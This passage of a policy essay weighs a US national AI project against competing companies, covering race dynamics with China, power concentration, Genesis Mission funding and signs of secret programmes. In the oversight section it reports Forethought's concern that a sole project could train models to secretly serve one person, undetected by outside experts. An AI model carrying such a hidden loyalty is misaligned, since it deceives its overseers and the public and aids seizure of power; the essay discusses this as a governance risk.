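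A merger would also stop American companies from cutting corners on safety to beat each other. However, competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could restrain them without a merger. The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is 36 months from some dangerous capability and China is 42. If a merger cut the American time to 27 months, the lead would grow from 6 months to 15, and the project could spend some of that time on safety. But if China responded by pooling its own resources and needed only 33 months, the lead would be 6 months again, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

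Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Competing companies have to sell good models to outsiders, while a project without rivals could keep its best model for the people who control it, which would make a coup easier. Rules could reduce this danger, though a government can repeal its own rules. For example, they could limit the project to the first stage of training and let many companies adapt and sell the result.

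People who favour public control answer that power is already too concentrated. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and is uneasy about both. Her comparison raises a problem for Ackerman's proposal, because nationalisation would take the decision from several executives and could give it to one president.

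Competing companies also have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct. Forethought fears that a sole project could train its models to secretly serve one person, with no independent expert able to discover it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board with legal power to block new training runs, an internal audit team, and a dissent channel in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case. These safeguards would help, but the people running them would mostly depend on the project for information. When Anthropic and OpenAI made separate discoveries in cryptography in 2026, officials had two sources to compare, which a merged laboratory would not have given them.

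Under a national project, the armed forces would no longer face refusals by private suppliers, but they would depend on a single source. In NSPM-11, Trump criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to obtain models from several. Other models were ready to replace Claude when the department removed it, but there might be none ready to replace a national model that turned out to have a serious flaw.

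Other countries might also fear that the United States would use such a model against them, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper considers a joint project with allies, which would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company's.

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable, but Forethought disagrees. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. If two developers each spent $20 billion on training and split a $50 billion market equally, both could still make a profit. The government can also protect its interests through contracts and partnerships.

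### Arrangements that need no nationalisation

Company researchers can get security clearances without becoming government employees, as some of OpenAI's staff have. A cleared team could adapt its employer's newest model to classified data inside a government building. The government would then have a model that nobody else had, without running its own laboratory.

The government is also planning secure computing sites. NSPM-11 gave White House officials until early September 2026 to draw up a roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities and a test range. The White House fact sheet describes the facilities as places to "run" future AI systems, which suggests they are meant more for using models than for training them. By early December there was no public sign of a site built under the roadmap, which is unsurprising because a large data centre takes about two years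 to build and the plan depends on money from Congress.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a public national AI project. It began in November 2025 and aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. These companies include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*).

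Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap spending on the Genesis Mission across three offices at about $468 million. OpenAI plans to spend more than 100 times that on compute in 2026. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limited its impact. He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

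The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a method for extracting rare-earth metals and faster design of specialised microchips. None of the twelve aims to train a general frontier model. But under NSPM-11, the department must also apply Genesis to national security, and any classified work would not appear in these announcements.

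A company could also keep its best model for its own staff and the government. Mythos 5 came fairly close to this in the summer of 2026, when only approved American organisations could use it. This arrangement needs no new law or building, so it is the easiest way for the frontier to move out of public view. But the company would give up most of its sales. If a model cost $10 billion to develop, a contract at the 2025 limit of $200 million would cover 2% of that. The company would need a much larger contract, or need to earn the money back by using the model in its own research.

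### Signs of a move into secret programmes

Several steps towards a government project would be visible from outside, but most of them could have another cause:

| Event | Other possible cause | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of leading researchers leave companies for unknown employers | New startups that are keeping quiet | Strong |
| The armed forces stop buying commercial models and do not replace them | A budget crisis | Strong |
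| Officials give AI chips a DX rating | A shortage of chips for running existing models | Moderate |
| Public models stop improving while companies' compute keeps growing | Safety concerns or technical trouble | Moderate |
| The government opens secure data centres | A need to run commercial models on secret data | Weak |

Some signs can be much stronger evidence than others. For illustration, someone might think there is a 5% chance that the frontier is moving into secret programmes. If they would expect new secure data centres 90% of the time if it were and 70% of the time if it were not, seeing them should raise the estimate only to about 6%. If they would expect a mass disappearance of researchers 50% of the time if it were and 2% of the time if it were not, seeing that should raise the estimate from 5% to about 57%.

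A model that a company kept for itself and the government might cause only one of these events, a slowdown in public releases. In 2026 companies were giving the national laboratories access to their models. If companies began asking the laboratories for access instead, that would be a very strong sign of a secret project.
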